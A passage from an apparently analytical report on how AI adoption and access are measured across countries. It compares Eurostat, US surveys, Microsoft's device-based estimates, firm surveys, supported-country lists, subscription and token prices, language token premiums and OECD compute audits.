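| Aged 16 to 24 | 64% |
| Aged 25 to 64 | 33% |
| Aged 65 to 74 | 7% |
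| High level of education | 49% |
| Medium level of education | 26% |
| Low level of education | 22% |

The small gap between the bottom two education groups is probably misleading, because the lowest group includes teenagers who are still at school.

Eurostat also asked non-users for their main reason. Of those who answered, 64% felt no need for the tools, 14% weren't sure how to use them, 9% didn't know about them and 7% had privacy or security concerns. That leaves about 6% for all other reasons, including price. Most European non-users therefore choose not to use the tools rather than lack access to them, though some may not have made an informed choice. In an interview for *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and others* (Yanatma, 2025), Colin van Noordt, a researcher at KU Leuven, said that many people don't know what they would use AI for.

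The Maltese digital agency MDIA reports that 39% gave "no need" as their reason for not using AI, instead of 64%. Both figures can be correct if 39% is a share of everyone and 64% is a share of people who were online but didn't use AI. In Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 94% of people had recently been online. If 33% used AI, 61% were online but didn't use it, and 64% of that 61% is 39% of everyone. So Eurostat seems to have asked only people who were online for their reasons, which leaves out those most likely to lack access.

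Rankings can also change depending on whether the percentages are of internet users or of all people. Greece, Estonia and Denmark tie at 49% among internet users. Among all people, Denmark is at 48% but Greece is at 44%, because about a tenth of Greeks are offline.

Even a large official survey can go wrong in one country. *Who uses AI in Europe* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that only 2.1% of Hungarians said they used generative AI privately, 1.3% for work and 0.6% for formal education. Together these groups make up at most 4% of Hungarians. But Hungary was not among the three EU countries with the lowest overall use, so its overall share should be above the 22.5% of Bulgaria, the third-lowest. Markeviciute suggests that AI use may be taboo in some countries, but people who hid their use out of embarrassment would presumably have hidden it in the overall question too. A fault in the questionnaire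 or the data processing seems more likely.

### Online panels, question wording and unnoticed use

No survey like Eurostat's seems to cover low-income countries. Misra and colleagues quote Khan, Umer and Faruqe (2024), who wrote that a lack of data on national AI use prevented quantitative research on such countries. According to Euronews (2026), OECD survey figures show that more than a third of people in its 38 member countries used generative AI in 2025, but most of those countries are rich.

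The cheap alternative is an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. A panel of this kind leaves out everyone who is offline, which causes an error of

share of people left out × (AI use among those covered − AI use among those left out)

In Velmar, 80% of people are online, and 18.75% of those online use AI. A perfect sample of internet users would overstate national adoption, which is 15%, by 3.75 points. The error is much larger where fewer people are online. Misra and colleagues put internet access in low-income countries at 27%, so if 20% of those online used AI, the national share would be 5.4%.

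Panel members are rarely typical of internet users either. If four fifths of Velmar's panel lived in the capital, the panel would show AI use of 56%, nearly four times the true share. Weighting the answers by age and sex would not correct this unless the panel also had the right mix of urban and rural people. A ranking based on such panels could therefore put poor countries above rich ones because only the best-connected people in poor countries take part.

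American surveys show how much method and wording can matter, even where nearly everyone is online. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), gives quarterly results from an online survey. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports a Pew Research Center survey of over 5,000 adults. The polling company Verasight published its own survey in *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026), and PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* reports one by the research company SSRS.

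| Survey | Population | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 | Adults | Uses AI chatbots | 49% |
| Bick and colleagues, second quarter of 2026 | Aged 18 to 64 | Uses generative AI, no period stated | 61.8% |
| Verasight, December 2025 to January 2026 | Adults | Used AI tools in the past month | 64% |
| SSRS, May 2026 | Adults | Used an AI platform in the past week | 65% |

A shorter period should give a lower figure, because everyone who used AI in the last week also used it in the last month. Here the shortest period has the highest figure. Some of the difference may reflect growth in AI use or sampling error, since SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) surveyed only about 1,000 people and has a margin of error of about 3 points. But neither seems enough to explain its 16-point gap with Pew. The definition of AI and the choice of respondents probably matter more. Excluding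 offline people can't explain SSRS's high figure, though, because SSRS recruits its panel by phone and post, which brings in people without internet access.

European surveys are also hard to reconcile. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* reports a European Commission poll from February and March 2026. A year earlier, Eurostat found that 33% had used these tools in the previous three months. If use had grown by a fifth, as Microsoft estimates for the Global North over roughly that period, the three-month share would have reached 39%. That would still be slightly below the poll's 40% weekly share, although the three-month share should be higher because it also counts less frequent users.

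Surveys can also miss people who use AI without knowing it, for example when they read a generated summary above a search engine's links. Eurostat's examples probably help people recognise chatbots, but its wording about creating content could exclude those who only ask questions. According to EMARKETER, searching for information is the most common reason employed Americans give for using chatbots. No published study seems to measure how many people use AI unknowingly, so the size of this error is unknown. It is an error only if reading an AI summary should count as adoption.

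### How the definition changes a firm's answer

The main official source on American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, from September 2023 to October 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November 2025 it began asking about use "in any business function" instead. TechInformed reports that adoption had reached about 10% under the old wording and averaged about 18% under the new by the end of the year. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements should have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one. The Bureau rightly began a new series instead of presenting the jump as growth.

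The result also depends on whether every firm counts equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by their number of employees:

weighted share = Σ n_i a_i / Σ n_i

where n_i is the number of people that firm i employs and a_i is 1 if it uses AI and 0 if not. Suppose Velmar has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 50 each, and that 13 of the small firms and 5 of the large ones use AI. That is 18% of firms. But the 18 firms employ 315 of the 950 workers, or 33%. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gives almost the same pair of figures, 18% and 32%. The 32% includes everyone who works at a firm that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves.

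The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the official firm survey with two others, one of individuals and one of senior business leaders. Together, these sources give five figures for AI at work in the United States:

| What counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | about 10% |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| Workers at firms that use AI in any business function | 32% |
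| Individuals who say they use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Adoption in the survey of senior leaders | 78% |

More people say they use AI for work than are employed by firms that report using it. Some employees probably use chatbots without telling the person who fills in the company's questionnaire. Surveys of business leaders tend to give high figures because they over-represent large companies. Stanford HAI reports an even higher figure, 88% of organisations, from a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

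The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 37% of firms with at least 250 employees did.

Eurostat's enterprise survey found that 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025, including 55% of large firms and 19% of small and medium-sized ones. The overall figure is similar to the American one, but the two are not directly comparable. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Eurostat's survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers and several sectors, including finance. The American survey includes very small firms, which tend to use AI less. Eurostat also counts older techniques, and the most common type of AI in its survey was software that analyses written language, used by 12% of firms.

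Question wording matters even more in Europe than in the United States. The St. Louis Fed finds that the share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is five times the share that use it in production, so a government could get a more flattering figure by choosing the broader question. Reports can also confuse percentages with percentage points. Markeviciute reports a 12.3% increase in EU firms' AI use since 2021, but adoption rose by 12.3 percentage points, from 7.7% to 20.0%, a 160% increase.

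### Eurostat and Microsoft compared

Eurostat's large household survey covers nearly the same population as Microsoft's AI User Share, so it can be used to check Microsoft's estimates. In most countries, Eurostat's interviews took place in the second quarter of 2025. The Microsoft estimates closest in time are from Misra and colleagues, for the first half of 2025.

The table includes every country for which both figures were available. The Eurostat shares come from Yanatma, with decimals from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025) and The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) where available. The other shares are whole numbers, so rounding can change some gaps by half a point.

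| Country | Eurostat | Microsoft | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 56% | 45.3% | +10.7 |
| Denmark | 48.4% | 26.6% | +21.8 |
| Switzerland | 47% | 32.4% | +14.6 |
| Finland | 46% | 25.6% | +20.4 |
| Netherlands | 45% | 36.3% | +8.7 |
| Ireland | 44.9% | 41.7% | +3.2 |
| Greece | 44.1% | 17.7% | +26.4 |
| Belgium | 42% | 33.5% | +8.5 |
| Sweden | 42% | 31.2% | +10.8 |
| Spain | 38% | 39.7% | −1.7 |
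| France | 37% | 40.9% | −3.9 |
| Germany | 32% | 26.5% | +5.5 |
| Poland | 23% | 26.4% | −3.4 |
| Bulgaria | 22.5% | 25.4% | −2.9 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 20% | 18.2% | +1.8 |
| Italy | 19.9% | 25.8% | −5.9 |
| Serbia | 19% | 19.7% | −0.7 |
| Romania | 17.8% | 15.3% | +2.5 |

The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a country's two ranks and n is the number of countries. If countries with the same rounded share also share a rank, Σd² is 392, and ρ is 1 − 2,352/5,814, or 0.60. The two sources agree moderately well, but mostly because both put the same few countries near the bottom. Among the 12 countries where Eurostat found more than 30% use, the rank correlation is only 0.08. Correlations are usually weaker among similar countries, but these 12 range from 32% to 56%, and Microsoft's ranking of them is almost unrelated to Eurostat's.

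The gaps between Microsoft's and Eurostat's figures are largest in Greece, Denmark and Finland. Microsoft's figures for Denmark, Germany, Poland, Italy, Finland and Bulgaria are within 1.3 points of one another, while Eurostat's shares for the same six countries range from 20% to 48%.

Age range may explain some of the gaps between Eurostat's and Microsoft's figures. Eurostat includes people aged 65 to 74, who rarely use AI, while Microsoft's estimate covers ages 15 to 64. If, in every country, the older group is a seventh of Eurostat's population and 7% of them use AI, removing them raises a country's share from s to (s − 1) × 7/6, where s is a percentage. France rises to 42%, Spain to 43%, Poland to 26% and Bulgaria to 25%, all close to or above Microsoft's estimates. Only Italy, at 22%, remains clearly below. But the same correction raises Denmark to 55%, more than twice Microsoft's figure,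 so the difference in age range can't explain why Eurostat's figures are much higher than Microsoft's in some countries.

Timing can't explain Denmark's gap either. Microsoft's figure for Denmark in the first quarter of 2026 was 31.2%, still 17 points below what Eurostat had found a year earlier. Eurostat's three-month period includes occasional users whom a monthly measure would miss. But this could account for the whole gap only if nearly half of the Danes who used AI in a three-month period didn't use it in a typical month. That is unlikely, given that the European poll found 40% weekly use.

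Microsoft's blending of national figures with the world average could well explain the Danish gap. Suppose Danish Microsoft users were twice as likely to use AI as the world average but shared data at only a tenth of the average rate. The blended figure would be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.1 times the world average, and nearly all of Denmark's lead would disappear. Outsiders can't confirm this explanation without Denmark's actual data-sharing rate.

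Blending is a weaker explanation for Greece, because Microsoft's estimate for Greece is far below the cluster around 26%. Greeks mostly use AI outside work. Yanatma reports that 41% used it privately and 16% for work, compared with 28% and 27% in the Netherlands. If private use happens mainly on phones, a method that starts from Windows PCs could easily miss much of it. Private use on phones can't be the main reason in Denmark or Finland, where more than a quarter of people use AI for work, among the highest shares in the EU.

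Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that Microsoft's figure excludes AI features inside other software. A Dane who uses an assistant only within a word processor would count in Eurostat's survey but not in Microsoft's estimate. The exclusion could matter most in countries with highly digital workplaces, but neither Eurostat nor Microsoft publishes the data needed to test this.

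Eurostat's figures could also be wrong, because national institutes choose different mixes of personal, phone and online interviews, people who like technology may be more willing to answer, and translations of the question may differ. The published tables don't show how much any of this affects a country's share.

Other evidence favours Eurostat's figures for Denmark and Finland. In the separate survey of firms, Denmark came first in the EU with 42% and Finland second with 38%, while Poland had 8%. Danes also used Claude about 25% more per head than Germans in August 2025, although Microsoft gives the two countries the same share. There is also little sign that Eurostat exaggerates overall use. According to Markeviciute, OpenAI declared 120.4 million active users in the EU in 2025. For ChatGPT alone, that is equivalent to about 36% of the EU's roughly 330 million people aged 16 to 74. Some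 users are younger than 16 and some may have several accounts, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a true share far below Eurostat's 33%.

Microsoft's 26.6% for Denmark is therefore probably much too low. Denmark ranks first in the EU in Eurostat's survey, which doesn't support the claim by both Stanford HAI and Misra and colleagues that Denmark stands out as a rich country that uses AI less than its income would predict. For Greece, where firms rarely use AI, it is harder to say how much of the gap is Microsoft's error.

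### Where the 53% comes from

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says generative AI reached nearly 53% "population-level adoption" within three years of ChatGPT's release. Readers could easily mistake this for a world figure, but Microsoft put AI use at 17.8% of the world's working-age people in the first quarter of 2026.

According to a footnote in the Stanford report, the 53% comes from the survey by Bick and colleagues, which covers only Americans aged 18 to 64, and the chart combines all the surveys from each year. The four quarterly figures for 2025 were 48.0%, 51.9%, 54.5% and 55.9%, which average 52.6%.

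The same chapter gives Microsoft's estimate of 28.3% for the United States in the second half of 2025. One of its headline findings includes both numbers in one paragraph without identifying the 53% as a US figure too. The chapter also describes Microsoft's figures as "survey-based", although they come from device data, and lists the United Arab Emirates at 54% in the text but 64% in a chart.

Changing one thing at a time connects the two headline figures:

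| Figure | Share |
|---|---|
| World, Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | 17.8% |
| United States, Microsoft, same quarter | 31.3% |
| United States, Bick and colleagues, same quarter | 57.9% |
| United States, Bick and colleagues, average for 2025 | 52.6% |

Moving from the world to the United States multiplies the figure by 1.76. Switching from device data to the survey multiplies it by another 1.85, and going back to 2025 reduces it by 9%. The change of method therefore has a slightly larger effect than the change of population. Several differences could contribute to the factor of 1.85. Bick and colleagues ask whether people use generative AI without specifying a period, their respondents can count AI on phones and inside other software, and people who answer online surveys may use AI more than others. The published data don't separate these effects.

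The ratio of survey shares to Microsoft's estimates varies too much between countries to justify multiplying Microsoft's world figure of 17.8% by 1.85, which would imply that a third of the world's working-age people use AI. In the European comparison, the survey share is 2.5 times Microsoft's in Greece but only 0.8 times in Italy. Microsoft's method may well produce estimates that are too high in countries with few computers. The 17.8% could be wrong by several points in either direction, but a world figure of 53% is far less plausible, because it would mean that about 2.8 billion working-age people used generative AI in 2025, roughly half of everyone online.

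## Audits of availability, price, language and computing power

Even a perfect count of AI users would not show how many non-users could use AI if they wanted to. Researchers can study access directly by checking where companies offer their models, what the models cost, how well they handle local languages and where the computers that run them are. These audits need neither interviews nor company records, so they can cover nearly every country. It is harder to infer from a condition, such as a price, whether people can use AI.

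### Supported-country lists

AI companies publish lists of the places where they offer their services. An auditor can turn such a list into an indicator by scoring each listed country 1 and every other country 0. In mid-2026 the main places missing from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, a list of about 200, were China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela. About 1.75 billion people live in those nine places, a fifth of the world's population, and four fifths of them are in China.

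Counting countries is a poor way to summarize availability because it ignores population. Google once advertised its Gemini web app as available in over 230 countries and territories. Google's list for developers includes Antarctica and Heard Island, which have no permanent inhabitants, but not China. Weighting each country by population avoids this problem.

Companies also make different decisions about the same country. Google offers developers direct access to Gemini in Venezuela, which OpenAI leaves out. It doesn't offer that access in Afghanistan or Myanmar, which have nearly 100 million people combined, although OpenAI offers ChatGPT in both. Google suggests that people outside its list try Gemini through its cloud platform, so a country's absence from a list doesn't always rule out access.

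A country's place on the list doesn't guarantee access either. OpenAI blocks customers who use a payment method from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. A Russian living in Velmar could therefore lose an account by paying with a Russian bank card. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be physically in a supported place and to have a phone number from one, according to its *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. The lists also don't record whether governments block the services. If OpenAI added China, China's internet filters would still keep most people out.

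Some people in unsupported countries use ChatGPT anyway. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT in scientific papers on the preprint servers bioRxiv, medRxiv and arXiv, and found more of them in papers from countries where ChatGPT was prohibited. Language may explain part of this, because English isn't the main language in any of those countries and scientists who write in a second language have more use for a chatbot that edits. The finding shows that a 0 doesn't mean nobody has access. But scientists are better than most people at getting round a block, so it is little help in estimating how many ordinary Iranians or Cubans have access.

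### Models released to selected users

A list of countries also can't show that a company offers different models to different people in the same country. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported that Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced on 28 October 2026, topped a leading ranking of AI models while only selected cybersecurity teams could use it. Google planned to widen access through Fairwind, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners. According to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Fairwind has over 650 partners, including national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms; applicants go through a background check, and only their internal security teams may use the model.

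Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). But consumers need Google's AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the United States. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, found no timeline for cheaper plans.

Suppose an index gives Velmar a 1 if its people can use the top-ranked model. Velmar scores 1 on 27 October and 0 the next day, although nobody there has lost access to anything. Its score returns to 1 on 10 November, unless the index also requires a plan that ordinary people can afford. If access for anyone in the country is enough, one Velmar bank in the Fairwind programme would keep the score at 1 throughout, even if only 40 of its employees could use the model.

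A better measure is graded, dividing the score of the best model that people can use by the score of the best model that exists. But the result depends on the test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Carbon scores 53.9% on a test of office workflows, while Claude Opus 5.5, which Carbon had displaced at the top of the ranking, scores 42.5%. People with Opus but not Carbon would therefore have had 79% of the best performance. On one of the coding tests, Opus scores 45.5% and Carbon 41.1%, so lacking Carbon would not have lowered their result.

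Anthropic's top models are even harder to code as available or unavailable. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable is on general release, while Mythos is only for vetted security teams and life scientists. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas. On a test of scientific research, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The difference between the models hardly matters to a translator, but it could matter a great deal to someone searching for flaws in a hospital's network.

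About 50 partners got early access to Mythos Preview, the first model in this series, in April 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would follow. Before that announcement, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Europe's regulators couldn't properly assess the model's risks because they had no access to it, even though Claude was on sale across the continent. Coding access by an organisation's home country can miss benefits elsewhere, because most of the new partners also provide critical infrastructure to other countries. If one of them uses Mythos to repair its software, customers in Velmar benefit without having access to the model.

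Access can also end suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for all its customers to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a security review. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. An audit on 20 June would have marked the models as unavailable in every country, and one in August might have missed the episode. The share of days in the year on which a model was available, here about 95%, is more informative than either snapshot. No country-level indicator can properly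 represent the order itself, because it applied to people by nationality rather than location.

### Subscription prices and local incomes

Studies of affordability usually compare the price of a subscription with average income. *Artificial Intelligence for the few*, an analysis published on Substack, counts ChatGPT Plus as affordable in a country if its price of $20 a month is at most 2% of gross national income per head. It then uses affordability as a proxy for access, so people who can't afford a model count as having no access to it. The income a country needs is

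income needed = 12 × monthly price / threshold

which for Plus is $240 / 0.02, or $12,000 a year. *LLeMpower* (2024) applies a threshold of 10% to the same $20 plan and finds it affordable only in the top 56% of countries.

| Plan | Monthly price | Income needed at 2% | Income needed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go in India | about $4.50 | $2,700 | $540 |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $12,000 | $2,400 |
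| Google AI Ultra | $100 | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro | $200 | $120,000 | $24,000 |

The threshold matters as much as a fivefold change in price, and neither study has strong grounds for the one it uses. The 2% threshold comes from a United Nations target for the price of broadband. There is a case for a lower threshold for AI subscriptions because they are an extra cost on top of broadband, and for a higher one because they may help people earn money.

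*Artificial Intelligence for the few* concludes that only "a handful of wealthy, developed nations" can afford ChatGPT Plus. But under the paper's own rule for affordability, every member of the World Bank's high-income group can afford it. That group has more than 80 members and starts at an income of about $14,000 per person. China also meets the rule, although OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there.

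The conclusion about ChatGPT Pro is more accurate. No country in the analysis has an average income as high as the $120,000 needed to afford Pro, and in Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti a year's subscription costs more than the average annual income. Within the United States, the analysis finds that only the top 20% of earners can afford Pro and that the bottom 10% can't afford even Plus.

That last step is the right one, and the international comparison needs it even more. A country's average income can be above the threshold while most of its people are below it. If incomes follow a log-normal distribution, a common approximation, then

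share who can pay = 1 − Φ[(ln T − ln m + σ²/2) / σ]

where T is the income needed, m is the average income, σ is the spread of log incomes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that average income is $15,000 in Torvia and $6,000 in Ostrin, and that σ is 0.8 in both, which makes them fairly unequal. A test based on averages finds Plus affordable for everyone in Torvia and nobody in Ostrin. The formula gives 45% in Torvia and 10% in Ostrin.

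*A Nationwide Snapshot of Starlink Affordability* (2026) compares the lowest price of Starlink's satellite internet service at each American location with the local distribution of household incomes, divided into 16 brackets. Even at the base price, about $57 a month in the first year, the service would cost 20% of households more than 2% of their income. Few poor countries publish incomes in such detail, but national estimates of inequality would be enough for a rough version of this comparison.

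### Free tiers, regional plans and falling prices

The biggest weakness of using payment as a proxy for access is that people can use chatbots without paying. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that among students who used AI at Middlebury, a selective American college, 88.1% used the free version of ChatGPT and only 11.4% paid for any AI service. A measure that equated payment with access would miss nearly nine tenths of these users.

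People on free plans still have to pay for a phone and a connection. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) cites World Bank data showing that a gigabyte of mobile data cost about 5% of average monthly income in Africa in 2023, more than twice the UN target. It also cites an estimate that 53% of people in poor countries own a mobile phone, compared with 97% in developed countries. Those phones include basic ones that can't run a chatbot app. For many people in poor countries, the price of a phone and a connection is probably a greater obstacle than the price of ChatGPT Plus.

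Using a single dollar price also leaves out regional differences in plans and prices. Anthropic varies the price of Claude Pro by region. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* calls Plus OpenAI's cheapest plan, but OpenAI had been selling ChatGPT Go in India since August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, or about $4.50. That is almost exactly 2% of average income in India. Go offers less than Plus, so the two prices aren't directly comparable, and an auditor has to record which models each plan includes and how much use it allows.

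The proxy works better for the most capable models, which free and cheap plans often leave out. If people can spend 2% of their income on a subscription, they need to earn $60,000 a year to afford Carbon on the AI Ultra plan, five times as much as for Plus. A study based on the $20 plan can therefore understate how many people lack access to the most capable models, even though it overstates how many lack access to any AI.

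People can also pay by use instead of subscribing. AI companies charge developers by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Since 1 December, Carbon has cost $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, twice its introductory price. A 500-token question costs 0.2 cents and a 2,000-token answer, including any hidden reasoning, costs 4 cents, for a total of 4.2 cents. Twenty dollars would buy about 475 such exchanges, but only for someone with an accepted payment card who can either set up a developer account or find an app that charges the same rates.

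### The OECD's price database

The OECD tracks what developers pay by collecting the catalogue prices of models from cloud providers' websites. OECD's *AIKoD data* covers models from developers in 14 countries, sold by 51 cloud providers. Since output usually costs more than input, the OECD combines them into one price:

price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × reasoning coefficient

For Carbon at its December price, the formula without the reasoning adjustment gives 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 20, or $8 per million tokens. The coefficient should raise the price of models whose users are billed for reasoning they don't see. But the OECD defines it as visible output divided by total output, which is always below 1 for such models and would lower their price. If Carbon produced three hidden tokens for every visible one, the formula as written would give $4.25, while the correct result is $23.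 The OECD may well have inverted the ratio only in its description, not in its calculations.

In *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, André, Bétin and colleagues used these data to build a quality-adjusted price index. The index fell by 80% in two years, or about 55% a year. Each month, cheaper or better models replaced about 30% of those with the best combinations of price and performance.

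This is good evidence that a given level of ability soon becomes affordable, but weaker evidence about the newest models, whose prices don't have to fall. *LLeMpower* and *Artificial Intelligence for the few* appeared more than a year apart, but both used a price of $20 for Plus. Subscribers gained from better models rather than a lower price, and someone who couldn't afford $20 in 2024 gained only from better free models.

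The database has two other limits as a measure of access. It averages a model's price over all providers, although a poor user cares about the lowest price. If four providers charge $1 and a fifth charges $6, the database records $2. It also assigns models to countries by the location of company headquarters, so it doesn't show what buyers in Velmar pay. The OECD adds that access restrictions make the data less complete for some countries, including China.

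### Languages and tokens

Researchers usually compare a model's performance across languages by translating one exam into each of them. *LLeMpower* used GPT-4's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects, and concluded that most of the benefit went to English-speaking countries. The gaps have narrowed since. In OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the model answered about 90% of translated MMLU questions correctly in French, Hindi and Korean. It answered about 80% correctly in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, so it still made about twice as many errors in Yoruba as in the other three.

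Translated exams have the advantage of using the same questions in every language. But many MMLU questions are about American law and history, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a model can write well. Exams originally written in a language are closer to what its speakers need. Microsoft cited one of these, the Korean university entrance exam, as evidence of rapid improvement. GPT-3.5 did very badly on it, and was the best model on ChatGPT's free plan at the time, so Koreans who didn't pay got poor Korean as well as a weaker model. Tests of a company's best model can therefore miss a language gap that affects people on cheaper plans. Korean also has far more text online than most languages, so it is a poor guide to how quickly models will improve in, say, Yoruba.

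To turn language scores into a country figure, an auditor needs to know which languages people can use. Official languages are a bad guide to this. Cameroon's official languages are English and French, but *Where there's a will there's a way* notes that people speak English in only two regions. An index based on official languages would count all Cameroonians as well served. People who can't read also need a model that handles speech.

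The tests should also cover what people want to use AI for. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports that users in lower-income regions are more likely to see AI as a tool for learning and starting a business, while those in richer countries more often see it as a way to manage their own lives. Scores on school exam questions may therefore be fairly relevant in poor countries, but MMLU does not test whether a model can draft a convincing loan application in Yoruba.

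Language affects price as well as quality, because the software that splits text into tokens needs more of them for languages that were rare in the data used to design it. The extra cost is

token premium = tokens in the language / tokens in English for the same text

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for a short greeting, before and after it changed this software.

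| Language | Tokens before | Premium before | Tokens after | Premium after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 1.0 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 90 | 3.3 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 5.4 | 33 | 1.4 |

At Carbon's price, an answer that takes 1,000 tokens in English costs 2 cents. The same answer in Gujarati would cost 2.8 cents with a premium of 1.4, and 10.8 cents with a premium of 5.4. One greeting is a tiny sample, and OpenAI chose it to show an improvement, so the premium for ordinary Gujarati text may differ. An audit would need to measure the premium on longer texts and separately for each company's models.

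Subscribers who pay a flat rate don't pay the premium directly, but it can still affect them because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. With a premium of 5.4, the longest document that fits in Gujarati is less than a fifth as long as the longest that fits in English.

Local developers can close some of these gaps without waiting for the largest companies. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model. Its developer built it on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen 3 is open-weight, so anyone can download and adapt it. For newer work the developer switched to Google's Gemma, another open-weight model, which needs less computing power, fits on phones and can be trained for speech. An audit that tests only ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would miss models like Sunflower. But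 a model that handles Ugandan languages well may be much weaker than those three at other tasks.

### Counting data centres by chip

The OECD audits computing power by asking which chips cloud companies rent out in each country. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, counted cloud regions, the geographic areas in which a company groups its data centres. The OECD now counts availability zones, which are smaller units within regions, and works as follows:

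1. Ask the systems of seven cloud companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba) which chips customers can rent in each zone.
2. Put every chip in one of four tiers: able to train AI models, able to adapt them (fine-tuning), able only to run them, or unsuitable for AI.
3. Give each zone the tier of its best chip, with a separate category for zones that have none of these chips.
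4. Add up the zones in each country, and calculate the share in each tier.

Such counts show that computing power for AI is spread very unevenly across countries. Lehdonvirta's group reported in 2025 that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres. Its members had earlier divided the world into a "Compute North" with the chips to develop AI and a "Compute South" that has to rent them from others.

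The method is transparent and easy to repeat, but it measures whether a type of chip is present, not how many there are. A zone with a handful of Nvidia A100 chips, which date from 2020, gets the same top-tier rating as a zone with 50,000 of the far more powerful B300. The OECD acknowledges that companies don't disclose quantities. It also says it will add other providers, such as Huawei, CoreWeave and Oracle. Until it does, a country can appear to lack chips that one of these providers rents out there. Google's TPU v3 appears in both of the top two tiers, so it is unclear how the OECD classifies a zone where that is the best chip.

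The shares are easier to misread than the counts. If 12 of Torvia's 20 zones are in the top tier, its share is 60%. Pelland, whose only zone is in the top tier, gets 100%. If Pelland then opens a second zone for ordinary websites, its share falls to 50%, although its AI capacity hasn't changed.

Location is also a poor guide to who may use the chips. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new American rules on access to data centres abroad are delaying Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The data centres are still in the same countries, so the OECD's count would not change.

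### When remote computing is enough

Most people don't need a data centre in their own country to use a chatbot. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* explains that its global service sends each request to whichever region has spare capacity. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach a server 10,000 kilometres away and come back. This delay is negligible when an answer takes several seconds, but it can matter for a spoken conversation or for controlling a machine.

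Domestic computing power matters more when the law requires data to stay in the country. Anthropic guarantees that Claude will process data within a chosen region in Europe, the United States, Canada and parts of Asia and the Pacific, including India and Japan, but it names no region in Africa or Latin America. A Kenyan student can use the global service, but a Kenyan hospital that is barred from sending patient records abroad can't, even if the price falls.

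Governments also want domestic computing power as protection against being cut off. Chips alone would not have protected anyone in June 2026, because Anthropic switched off the models themselves. A country would also need a model it can run without the developer's permission, which in practice means an open-weight model or one of its own.

Training local models doesn't always require domestic chips. A UN scientific panel concluded in November 2026 that developers can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel considers data the scarcest investment. The panel's conclusion fits Sunflower better than the idea that every country needs its own large data centre. But access to rented chips depends on the provider's government as well as on price,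 as Chinese developers have found.

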